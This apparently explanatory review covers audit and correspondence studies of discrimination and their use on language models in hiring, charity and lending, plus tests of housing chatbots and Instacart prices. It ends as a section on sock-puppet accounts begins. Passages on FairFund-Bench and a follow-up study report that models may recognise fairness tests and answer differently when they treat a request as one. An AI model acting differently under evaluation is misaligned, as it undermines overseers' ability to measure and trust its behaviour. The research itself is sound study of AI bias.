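# Audit and Correspondence Studies as Measures of the Social Effects of AI

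## How audit and correspondence studies work

An audit study is a field experiment in which researchers send testers or messages that differ in one trait to real decision makers, who do not know they are being studied. For example, two people with the same stated income ask the same agent about the same apartment, or an employer receives two equally good résumés under different names, and the researcher compares the responses. Social scientists have mostly used the method to measure discrimination by race and sex, and later by age, disability, religion, criminal record and other traits. A correspondence study is an audit conducted entirely in writing. The target is the person, organisation or AI system being tested. The signal is the detail that conveys the trait, most often a name. A callback is a favourable first response to an application, such as an invitation to interview.

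Audit studies record behaviour because surveys and interviews, though cheaper, rarely get truthful answers about discrimination. Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, explains that before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American employers and landlords could discriminate openly and often did not hide it. Since then, the risk of lawsuits and damage to their reputations has given them reason to hide it, and some may not recognise their own bias.

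### From housing testers to emails

The method began with activists. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) traces housing audits to the Committee on Civil Rights in East Manhattan, a New York group that had tested restaurants in a similar way in about 1950. In November 1953 and March 1954, its testers visited 27 property firms. A Black tester or couple asked about apartments of a certain type, then a white tester went to the same office with the same request, and the committee compared how they were treated. It found discrimination at 22 of the 27 firms. Turner and James (2015) note that the word "audit" comes from the groups that ran such tests, which saw them as measures of community practice. Results from 27 firms could not give a national rate of discrimination, but the committee was already using the basic design of an audit study, in which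 two matched requests go to the same target and researchers compare the responses.

Governments began using audit studies in the 1960s and 1970s. In Britain, the Race Relations Board, a public body that handled discrimination complaints, helped commission a study from W. W. Daniel, who doubted that interviews alone would persuade people with strong views on either side. He sent groups of three applicants (one white English, one white immigrant and one Black) to seek the same housing, jobs and services. His 1968 report helped bring about a law against racial discrimination in employment and housing. In 1977, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran 3,264 in-person tests across 40 metropolitan areas.

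Oh and Yinger describe how paired housing audits are run. The researchers choose and train testers, draw a random sample of advertised homes, and assign the two testers in each pair similar incomes and households. The testers visit the agent separately, usually in random order, and each fills in a report without talking to the other. The reports can include details such as how many homes the agent showed each tester and in which neighbourhoods. The weak point is the testers. Two people never match in everything an employer or agent might notice. Testers also often know what the study is about, which may affect how they behave. They cost so much that a study can afford only a few pairs, so one badly matched pair can distort the result.

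Paper applicants avoid most of these problems. In 1969 two British researchers, Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke, mailed two applications to each of 128 advertised white-collar jobs, taking care over details as small as the handwriting. Gaddis counts theirs as the first correspondence study. The approach stayed fairly rare until the 2000s, when job and housing applications moved online.

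*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) is the model for most later work. Bertrand and Mullainathan took real résumés from job-search websites and removed the names. They adapted Boston résumés for Chicago and Chicago résumés for Boston by substituting local schools and employers, then sorted them into a stronger and a weaker pool. To choose new names, they used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find those most distinctive of Black or white babies, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people did not think of them as Black names, though both are distinctively Black in the birth records.

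From July 2001 to May 2002, the researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs, typically with four résumés each, two strong and two weak. They randomly assigned a Black name to one résumé of each quality and a white name to the other. Of the 4,870 résumés, half had white names, and 9.65% of those drew a callback, or about one in 10, compared with 6.45% of those with Black names, or about one in 15. A white name increased callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience did. A better résumé also helped white applicants more. Their callback rate rose from 8.5% to 10.8%, while the rate for Black applicants rose from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase that chance could easily produce. Most employers treated the applicants equally, because in 83% of cases nobody got a callback.

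The same design works on any person or organisation that receives mail. Butler and Broockman (2011), in *Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?*, emailed 4,859 American state legislators in October 2008 to ask for help with registering to vote. Each legislator got one email, from either "Jake Mueller" or "DeShawn Jackson". This is a responsiveness study, which measures whether, how fast or how well an official or organisation replies. Here the outcome was whether any reply came by Election Day. When the email gave no hint of party, Jake got a reply 60.5% of the time and DeShawn 55.3%. This result is less robust than the results from hiring studies. The overall gap vanished in emails that mentioned a party's primary, and the average combines opposite tendencies, since white legislators of both parties favoured Jake by about 7 points while minority Democrats favoured DeShawn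 by 16.5.

### One study, step by step

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger hiring experiment, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, to find out whether a few companies account for most hiring discrimination or nearly all companies contribute to it. That question shaped every choice they made, beginning with which employers to study.

Earlier researchers had mostly answered whatever advertisements appeared. Kline and colleagues started from the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, split holding companies into brands with their own hiring websites, and kept the 108 firms that regularly posted enough entry-level jobs in enough places. Together these firms employed about 15 million people. The researchers planned to sample 125 jobs from each firm in five waves of 25, with every job in a different county so that the quirks of any one manager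 or town would average out. The pandemic stopped the work from March to August 2020, and some firms changed their websites in ways that blocked the researchers, so they sampled only 72 of the 108 firms in all five waves.

The researchers then used software to create fictitious applicants. Each had a high school near the job, two or three previous jobs in relevant work with local employers and, half the time, a two-year college degree. The software also varied the layout of the résumés. When employers required personality tests, the researchers filled them in so that every applicant would pass. This stage is meant to produce plausible, varied applicants whose differences are unrelated to the trait being tested.

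The team signaled race through applicants' names. They took the first names that Bertrand and Mullainathan had used and added ten more for each combination of race and sex from a database of North Carolina speeding tickets, counting a name as distinctive if more than 90% of the people with it were of one race. Combined with surnames from the census, these made about 500 full names for each race and sex, enough that no company saw the same name twice.

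The researchers planned to send each job eight applications, in four pairs. Within each pair, they randomly gave one applicant a Black name and the other a white one. They also randomised sex, age (from 22 to 58) and, for some applicants, membership of an LGBTQ school club or a line giving their pronouns. Because the draws were independent, one experiment could measure several effects. The researchers sent the pairs a day or two apart to make employers less likely to notice the experiment. Research assistants submitted most of the first wave by hand, and a program submitted most of the later applications. Some vacancies closed early, but 87% of the jobs received all eight applications.

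No two applicants to the same firm shared a phone number or email address, so the researchers could tell whom an employer was trying to reach. They counted any voicemail, text or email within 30 days as a contact. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjusting for other traits, region and wave, the gap is 2.1 percentage points. The gap is not large, but the white rate was higher in 12 of the 13 months of the study.

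The firms differed widely around that average. Chance makes measured gaps vary more between firms than the true gaps do. After Kline and colleagues corrected for this, the standard deviation of the racial gap between firms (a measure of their typical distance from the average) was still 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap itself. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average hid differences in how firms treated men and women, because some firms preferred men and others preferred women. Men and women did equally well overall, but the standard deviation between firms was 2.7 points.

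### What the comparison estimates

Behind all these studies is the same quantity. Take one application to one target. Let Y(1) be the target's response if the application carries the signal, for instance a Black name, and Y(0) the response if the same application carries the comparison name instead. Count a callback as 1 and silence as 0. The study estimates

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E means the average over all the applications and targets in the study. In words, τ is how much the signal changes the chance of a favourable response, on average.

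Each application goes out under one name or the other, so researchers can't observe how the same application would have fared under both. They instead estimate the average effect across a group by subtracting the callback rate without the signal from the rate with it. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, this was 6.45% − 9.65%, or −3.2 percentage points. The same method works whether each target receives both versions or only one, a choice that mainly affects precision and the risk of discovery. The result is only a group average, which is partly why Butler and Broockman kept the legislators in their study anonymous. They sent each office one email, so they couldn't know whether an office that ignored DeShawn would also have ignored Jake.

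Similar gaps in percentage points can look very different as percentages of the Black callback rate. Bertrand and Mullainathan's 3.2-point gap meant that white names got 50% more callbacks, while the 2.1-point gap in the later experiment meant 9% more. Most of that difference arises because the large firms in the later experiment contacted about 24% of all applicants, while the Boston and Chicago employers contacted only about 8%. The percentages therefore don't show that discrimination fell by four fifths. Two other American experiments that Kline and colleagues cite found gaps of 2.6 and 2.4 points, which were 17% and 23% of the Black callback rate.

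Researchers invent applicants because differences in how employers treat real ones are hard to interpret. Bertrand and Mullainathan give the standard reason, which is that employers know far more about applicants than researchers do. Two workers with the same schooling and experience in a survey may look different to an employer who reads their letters and meets them, so a difference in their outcomes could come from race or from something the survey left out. Researchers can adjust for what they have measured, but the remaining difference may still reflect things other than discrimination. Real applicants also choose where to apply, and those who expect unfair treatment may avoid the worst employers.

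Random assignment avoids this problem because a name picked by chance can be related to the rest of the résumé only by accident. This holds even for features that nobody recorded. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's sample, résumés with white names averaged 7.86 years of experience and those with Black names averaged 7.83, and 72% of each group had a college degree. In the 108-firm study, slightly more of the Black applicants than the white ones had a two-year degree (48.5% against 47.6%), which is one reason to adjust for such differences afterwards. These chance differences shrink as the sample grows, unlike unmeasured differences between real applicants, and researchers can use standard statistics to estimate how large they are likely to be.

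*Experimental Methods for Assessing Discrimination*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, states that a researcher cannot assign race. In-person testers differ in voice, manner and looks as well as race, so even a well-run paired test leaves some doubt about what caused any difference in treatment. A correspondence study avoids this problem by assigning only apparent race, through the name on the application. This securely establishes the effect of the name, but not what employers infer from it. The study also measures callbacks rather than job offers, and a study of advertised vacancies misses jobs that people fill through friends.

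### Where AI enters

AI can be the target in this design, as when an employer's software scores or rejects résumés before a person sees any. It can also write the materials, as when a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text) composes the application or the letter to an official.

An audit of AI follows the same logic. The researcher randomises the name and compares the rates, but Y is now the software's score or decision, or whatever the employer does after seeing it. Kline and colleagues came close to running such an audit, though they did not set out to. They sent all their applications through online portals, many run by outside vendors, and checked whether the racial gap varied by vendor. It varied little, so they judged that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain why firms differed. That inference is reasonable for applications sent from 2019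 to 2021, but it does not rule out a bias shared by all the vendors, which would show up in the average gap and not in the comparison between vendors.

In a laboratory evaluation, researchers test the model in a setting they have built. They give it résumés directly, with their own instructions, and record its scores. Because the model keeps no memory of earlier attempts, they can submit the same résumé under both names as often as they like. This lets them come very close to observing both Y(1) and Y(0) for a single application, which is not possible with a human employer. But no one's job depends on the scores, and the test leaves out most of the deployed system: the employer's own instructions to the software, the cut-off below which it rejects applicants, and the recruiter who may follow or ignore its advice. An audit through the employer's portal tests all of these together, but the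 researcher sees only whether the applicant gets a callback, and usually cannot tell whether the software or the recruiter was responsible.

When AI is the writer, the target is again a person, and researchers randomise authorship. They can send some officials a letter written by a constituent and others one written by a language model, or send all of them the same letter and disclose in only some copies that AI helped. In the first design, the letters can differ in length, tone and polish all at once, whereas the disclosure in the second changes only what the reader believes about the author.

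In the laboratory version, researchers recruit participants, show them the messages and record their ratings or any change of opinion. According to the National Research Council chapter, a laboratory gives researchers fine control and lets them measure the mental steps between a message and a response, which a field experiment seldom can. The chapter also describes three weaknesses: participants who know they are in a study may give the answer that seems acceptable, they are rarely drawn at random from the people of interest, and the results cannot show how often something happens in the world. Many laboratory findings about discrimination have not held up in the field, though others have held up or even been stronger there. One difference between the two settings is attention. Laboratory participants read the message because that is their task, whereas Butler and Broockman deliberately emailed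 legislators at the height of a campaign, when a busy office could easily leave an email unanswered.

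## Matched applications put to language models

To audit a language model, researchers keep the matched applications of the older experiments but send them to the model with a prompt, or written instruction, instead of to an employer. They start from a base profile, an application with no name or other sign of race or sex, and submit it under different names with the same prompt. Many also set the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it always pick the most likely next word, so its answers vary little between runs. Nearly all of this work tests the model on its own, not a deployed system.

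### One appeal, four requests

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) is a set of tests built around appeals for financial help. In one appeal, the writer needs a car to get to work but cannot afford to repair or replace it after an accident. They have dropped most of their shifts and are two months behind on rent. The writer's name is left blank, and Lukk might fill it in as Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes or Young Kim. A researcher can then ask a model for any of four different things.

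| Request | What the model receives | What it returns | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | One appeal under one name | A whole number from 1 to 5 | Difference in average score |
| Yes-or-no decision | One appeal under one name | 1 or 0 | Difference in approval rate |
| Ranking | Four appeals under four names | Four ranks, with 1 the highest priority | Difference in average rank |
| Money | Four appeals under four names | Four sums that add up to $10,000 | Difference in average dollars |

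FairFund-Bench uses all of these except the yes-or-no decision, which is common in audits of hiring.

When the model receives four appeals together, the test can be transparent or disguised. In a transparent test, all four people tell the same story about a damaged car, word for word, and only their names differ. Most models give each person $2,500. In a disguised test the stories differ too, so Emily Johnson may have the damaged car while Aisha Washington has lost her job after months of weak sales. If Emily gets more money, that answer alone is not evidence of racial bias, because the model may have given more weight to the car. Lukk therefore rotates names and stories through sets of four prompts, so that each race gets each story once and each place in the list once, and calculates the gap between races over the whole set.

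### Contradictory results from older models

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used a public records request to obtain real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, by changing the name, title and pronouns. They also replaced the applicant's college with one drawn at random from three large Texas universities, because a historically Black or women's college would have indicated the applicant's race or sex.

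Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, then scored each applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5. They rated women moderately higher than men and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones, although the racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. In further tests, run only on GPT-3.5, Gaebler and colleagues found the same pattern when they reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia, or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance.

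Lukk reports that Tamkin and colleagues (2023) found a similar tendency in Claude 2.0's yes-or-no decisions. Other researchers found the opposite. An and colleagues (2024) found that five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2, penalised women and minorities in yes-or-no decisions. Armstrong and colleagues (2024) and Lippens (2024) found the same in GPT-3.5's ratings.

Studies of GPT-3.5 therefore disagree, even when they all asked it for ratings, so differences between models cannot fully explain the conflicting results. The studies also used different résumés, jobs, applicant names and prompts, and companies often update a model without changing its name.

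Race and sex can also combine in ways that a separate average for each would miss. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that leading models in another large experiment favoured women but penalised Black men with identical qualifications. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes a simulation of résumé screening in which some systems discriminated, again especially against Black men.

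### Audits of newer models

Most of those models are now obsolete. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave the same task to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The study used 6,006 real entry-level job postings, chosen so that the employers resembled those in Kline and colleagues' experiment, and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each posting, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each prompt described one candidate and told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to inviting that candidate to a phone interview. The model received only the employer, job title, location and date from each posting, so it had little information about the work itself.

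Only discordant pairs, in which the model accepts one candidate and rejects the other, affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference is 510 pairs out of 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. Kline and colleagues found about the same gap among human employers, although GPT-3.5-turbo was far less selective, accepting 91% of candidates.

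None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those gaps were weak enough that they could be due to chance, given that 14 models were tested. The four models from 2026 ranged from GPT-5.4-mini, with no detectable gap, to GLM-5.1, which favoured Black names by 1.6 points. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, and ten of the 12 other models in that test favoured women, mostly by less than a point.

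The gap can be near zero even when the names affect individual answers. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs, about 7% of the total, but those answers favored the white candidate almost as often as the Black one. Some of these differences may be random, since a model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero.

Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, first pushed models past neutrality and later brought some of them back. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also suspected that post-training caused their results. Neither team tested this, for example by comparing the same model before and after post-training. The claim of a reversal over time also rests on a single model from 2023. Gaebler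 and colleagues had already found that models from that period, including GPT-3.5, favoured minorities, so a model's age is not enough to tell which group it favours.

*Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, covers how language models write and screen résumés. Elass (2024) had registered the basic design two years earlier in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. The researchers tell a model that the job seeker is a woman or a man, or don't mention sex. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes the main experiment, in which six models produced 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. Even after the researchers removed direct references to sex, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) could identify the intended sex 81% of the time. A model that screens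 such résumés can therefore respond to sex through the wording, even without a name.

Across all occupations, the average gap between men's and women's screening scores was close to zero. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, commenting on the paper in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), explains that opposite gaps cancelled out. Models gave lower scores to whichever sex was the minority in an occupation. The score gap was only about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations, and the gap in recommended pay averaged 1.6%, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. Small score gaps can still matter near a cut-off, and in occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, a woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screen. Kline and colleagues found that gaps cancelled out in a similar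 way among employers.

Carrasco Farré reports that asking the models to be neutral changed almost nothing, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, far more than the original gap. Bot Mutiny reports that more detail about education and experience reduced some differences in what the models wrote but did not remove every difference in how they scored the results.

Results can also depend on how a person's sex or race is signalled. In the same experiments, stating a person's sex and implying it with a name did not always produce the same pattern. Lukk cites two other studies from 2026 in which different signals led to conflicting conclusions about the same models. In a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, models produced positive statements about African Americans when race was explicit, but highly negative associations when only dialect conveyed it. Most of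 the hiring audits here use names, so they provide little evidence of how a model would treat an applicant whose writing suggests their race.

### Rating against ranking in FairFund-Bench

Some earlier results had suggested that the form of the question could explain part of the disagreement. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes a study in which models picked women more often than equally qualified men when choosing between them, but came close to parity when assessing résumés one at a time. Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B both preferred women when choosing from a group of candidates, but set lower salaries for women than for equally qualified men when assigning pay individually.

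Lukk designed FairFund-Bench to vary the format. It has 15 stories of need, five each about medical costs, rent and education. Each story has five versions, which differ in what caused the problem and how far the person is to blame. With four races and two sexes, this makes 600 appeals. Lukk chose 40 full names that people had rated as similarly competent and hardworking, so that a gap between names would be less likely to reflect those impressions. Lukk tested 14 models from seven companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

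When models rated one appeal at a time, they favoured minority claimants. On the five-point scale, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants placed an average of 0.067 places lower than white claimants, equivalent to losing one place in every 15 lists. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 places lower, but that estimate is compatible with no gap, and Black claimants did about as well as white claimants. The reversal is therefore statistically clear only for Asian claimants, whose gaps are small in both formats. In Lukk's study, the models always rated appeals singly and ranked them in groups, so the results cannot show whether ranking or the presence of other appeals made the difference.

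The disguise had a larger effect when models divided money. In transparent tests that varied race, the median model split the $10,000 equally every time. Grok 4.20 was the clearest exception, splitting it equally in about a third of cases. In disguised tests, the median model split the money equally 2% of the time. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102.

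The $121 is about 5% of an equal share. Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel and random variation raises the average. Disguised tests leave more room for random variation, because the models seldom give everyone the same amount. Some of the rise from $36 to $121 could therefore be noise rather than bias that the transparent test had hidden.

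The cause of a person's need mattered much more than their name. On average, models gave $469 more to people whose problems came from outside events than to people whose problems came from their own choices. People with a stigmatised problem such as heavy drinking received $795 more if they were getting help for it.

Lukk offers three possible explanations for the equal splits. The models may recognise a test of bias, they may have learned from similar tests in their training data, or they may be right to treat identical appeals identically. Lukk argues that equal splitting is specific to race and sex, because the models almost never split the money equally when the cause of need was the only difference. But the cause of need, unlike a name, is a plausible reason to give someone more or less, so a fairer comparison would vary something else that should not matter.

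### Testing the reversal in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) made that comparison in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, as part of a larger attempt to find Lukk's reversal in other settings. They combined each of Lukk's 40 names with 12 base profiles each for hiring, consumer lending and medical triage (deciding which patients need care most urgently). They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. Unlike Lukk, they told the models that rankings could include ties.

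As a control, Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models four copies of one application under names of the same race and sex, differing only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied all four applicants every time, as they did when only race differed. The ties are therefore not a special response to race, and a transparent ranking test like this one cannot reveal a preference. All of Vohra and Ravikiran's estimates for ranking come from disguised tests.

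In a new session, they also showed the models earlier requests and asked what each was for. The answers depended heavily on how they put the question:

| Request shown to the model | Chose "fairness test" from a list | Described a fairness test in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent, race differs | 100% | 89% |
| Transparent, only a hobby or neighbourhood differs | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised, race differs | 70% | 2% |
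| Disguised, race does not differ | 74% | 5% |

In the last row, models called most of the requests fairness tests even though the requests compared no races, so offering that option in the multiple-choice question probably prompted the answer. When they answered in their own words, the models rarely identified the disguised tests. Recognition matters because a model may answer differently when it treats a request as a test.

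Vohra and Ravikiran decided before collecting data that their main test would be whether the gap between Black and white job applicants changed direction between rating and ranking. They found no sign of this, but their estimate was too imprecise to exclude a reversal as large as Lukk's. They also planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants), three formats and three settings. None was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. When models made yes-or-no hiring decisions, they shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap was 0.2 percentage points.

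Failing to find a gap is weak evidence unless the study could have detected one, so they collected another 12,000 ranked job applications. They decided to do this after seeing the first results and reported it as an addition to the original plan. The combined data put the gap between Black and white applicants at 0.008 places and exclude one larger than 0.052. This is their strongest evidence, because Lukk's largest ranking gap was 0.067. But Lukk found that gap for Asian claimants and found none for Black claimants. The combined data show that Black job applicants do not face a ranking penalty of that size from these models on average, but do not directly test the penalty Lukk reported.

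In lending and triage, the ranking result is inconclusive for every group. The smallest gap between Black and white applicants that the study could reliably detect was 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, about 2 and 3.5 times Lukk's largest gap. The study could therefore have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's in either setting. It also never asked models to divide money, so it did not test the rise from $36 to $121.

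The ratings agree better with Lukk's. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending, about half the advantage in FairFund-Bench. In triage they scored 0.003 higher. The data rule out an advantage as large as Lukk's in all three settings. The estimates for hiring and lending would each be significant alone but are not after correction for multiple tests, so a small advantage remains plausible. Any advantage may depend on how people run the models. The main 2026 audits mostly turned off or limited the step-by-step reasoning that many models can do before answering. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned it on for two models, the advantage in hiring fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, although they treat this check as exploratory.

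Finally, they sent Lukk's original appeals to their five models and checked two gaps. Black claimants again received higher ratings and Asian claimants again received lower rankings, but neither gap was clearly different from zero. This suggests that something about the charity appeals may produce the reversal, but the data are too limited to establish that or identify the cause. The rule on ties could also explain the reversal, because Lukk's prompt asked for a strict order and a model with no preference still had to put someone last.

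The order of the list mattered about as much as applicants' race or sex. In a disguised test, the first applicant gained 0.11 places. That was 0.094 standard deviations, a common scale for comparing effects, while the largest gap between demographic groups was 0.049. The paper's title and abstract emphasize this difference, but it could be due to chance. Rotating the names keeps list position from distorting an audit's comparison between groups. If an employer pastes four résumés into a model without rotating them, the first applicant may have an advantage.

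Rewording the prompt had an effect of only about 0.01 points when Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications under each wording. The effect had at first seemed much larger. With the new instructions, Black applicants scored about 0.3 points lower than white ones, an apparent reversal. Vohra and Ravikiran traced this gap to a mistake in their own schedule, which had paired Black names with weaker applications in this part of the study. Under the original wording, those applications had averaged 2.96 points, against 3.39 for the ones with white names.

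## Testing AI systems in use from the outside

Outside such audits, someone who applies for a job or an apartment deals with a product built around a model, and the rest of that product can cancel the model's biases or add new ones.

### What surrounds the model

Companies usually give a model standing instructions that users never see. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* (2026) that many chatbots for renters combine scripted rules with a model that writes its own replies. A landlord's script can turn away a whole class of tenants even if the underlying model is fair.

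The size of a gap also depends on where the employer sets the cut-off. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and a model scores one group 0.05 points lower, about the size of the rating gaps in the charity and hiring audits. If 50% of the favoured group passes the cut-off, 47.5% of the other group will pass, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. If only 2.3% of the favoured group passes, 2.0% of the other group will, a gap of 0.3 points. But the disfavoured group gets about 14% fewer places at the higher cut-off than it would with equal scoring, compared with 5% fewer at the lower one.

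The model may also be only one of several steps in a hiring process. *Better Together*, a 2025 paper on AI-assisted recruitment, describes an experiment with real vacancies in which some applicants were invited to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview. A recruiter then saw the interview report, the résumé and a résumé score. Only about 25% of the invited applicants completed the interview. An audit of the interviewing model would miss those who didn't, and if one group dropped out more often, its members could lose jobs even though the model treated everyone who finished equally.

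The person making the final decision can overrule the software, but might not. Georgetown Law's *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* cites an experiment with simulated screening reports in which landlords relied mainly on the score, even though the underlying record often contained important context, such as a court's dismissal of an eviction case.

Personalisation makes testing harder still. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, treat a social media feed as a function of what the platform can see or infer about an account, such as the owner's age, and everything the account has seen and done so far. Each recommendation affects what the user does next, which affects later recommendations, so researchers can't submit the same input twice, as they can with a bare model. Although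 X has released the source code of its recommendation system, Morosini and colleagues point out that outsiders still cannot verify it without the model's weights (its learned parameters) and the data it runs on.

### Testers and an automated leasing agent

Elizabeth Richardson, a Black renter in Illinois, wanted to pay part of her rent with a Housing Choice Voucher, a federal subsidy for people on low incomes. An AI leasing agent on the website of Harbor Group, a national property manager, told her that the company would not accept the voucher. She complained to Open Communities, a fair-housing group near Chicago, which spent more than six months investigating the agent's replies in several states. In September 2023, Open Communities and Richardson sued Harbor Group and PERQ, the company that supplied the software.

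Open Communities (2024) reports that the investigation covered more than 100 properties, while WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers* reports more than 100 automated refusals. Neither source describes matched pairs or gives the number of enquiries that did not end in a refusal, so readers cannot calculate a refusal rate. A rate and a control group matter less here than in a résumé study, because a written statement that a property takes no vouchers is direct evidence of the policy.

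The group needed statistics to connect the policy to race. Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) reports that 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area are Black. The lawsuit rested on disparate impact, the legal principle that a neutral-looking policy can be unlawful if it mainly harms one group without good reason. An audit that varied only the renter's name could have found no gap, because the agent would have refused Black and white voucher holders alike.

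The parties settled in January 2024, so no court ruled on the allegations, and the defendants admitted no wrongdoing. Evanston Now reports that Harbor agreed not to reject voucher holders solely for their source of income and to report its voucher applications and denials in eight states for two years. PERQ agreed not to supply bots that automatically deny housing to voucher holders. Open Communities had described the agent as "preprogrammed", which suggests that the refusals were scripted rather than learned by a model.

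A later case used testers more explicitly. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement* (2026) describes a complaint that the alliance and two Pennsylvania groups filed in 2024 against Tenant Turner, whose software lets renters book property tours. Through testing and a review of listings, they found that a setting let landlords stop voucher holders from booking tours themselves. Tenant Turner removed the function and paid the groups $85,000, without admitting liability. The alliance does not describe the software as AI, but even if it contained a model, testing that model alone would have missed the setting, because landlords controlled it.

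Chatbots are easier to test than human agents. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that testers can start a conversation whenever they like and keep a word-for-word transcript, whereas earlier testers had to rely on memory. It also warns that a chatbot's replies can vary with the wording of a question. A single difference between two transcripts is therefore weak evidence, so testers need to repeat the same enquiry many times under each identity.

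### Volunteers and Instacart prices

Invented customers are less useful when a company may base its treatment of people on years of purchases, but volunteers can use their own accounts. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports a test that the think tank ran with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union on Instacart, a US grocery delivery service. Instacart had bought a company whose AI software helps retailers experiment with prices.

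The researchers ran five tests in September 2025, four by video call and one in a conference room. In each, volunteers opened Instacart, chose the same store and added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts at the same time. They took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. Because everyone shopped at once, ordinary price changes during the day could not explain the differences in price between shoppers. The people in the conference room saw the same kind of variation as those on the calls, so location was probably not the cause either, though only 14 people in the room supplied usable data.

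About 74% of the items had more than one price. Among those, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Totals for the whole basket differed by about 7%. At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly all the volunteers fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same prices. This looks more like shoppers were assigned to a few test groups than like each was given a separate price.

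The test gives much weaker evidence on why a shopper was placed in a particular group. The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and age, race, sex, income or previous use of Instacart. Instacart said it assigned customers to price tests at random, without using personal data. The findings fit that account but can't confirm it. Only 193 of the 437 participants sent in usable screenshots, and those were spread over five stores, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference between groups.

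Groundwork Collaborative's best-known figure is its estimate that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a family spends on groceries. A family would lose that much only if it got the highest basket price every time and was compared with a family that always got the lowest. Random assignment would make that unlikely unless people stayed in the same group for a long time, and a one-day test cannot show whether they did.

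It was hard to tell from outside even who set the prices. Instacart said that retailers control them. Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had copied Target's public prices and added its own charge. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Instacart was ending the programme that showed customers different prices for the same item.

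### Automated accounts on TikTok and X

Researchers who study recommendations often create "sock puppets", accounts with invented identities that software operates. They do this because volunteers can't change their age or politics for a study, and few would let a researcher control what they watch for a week.

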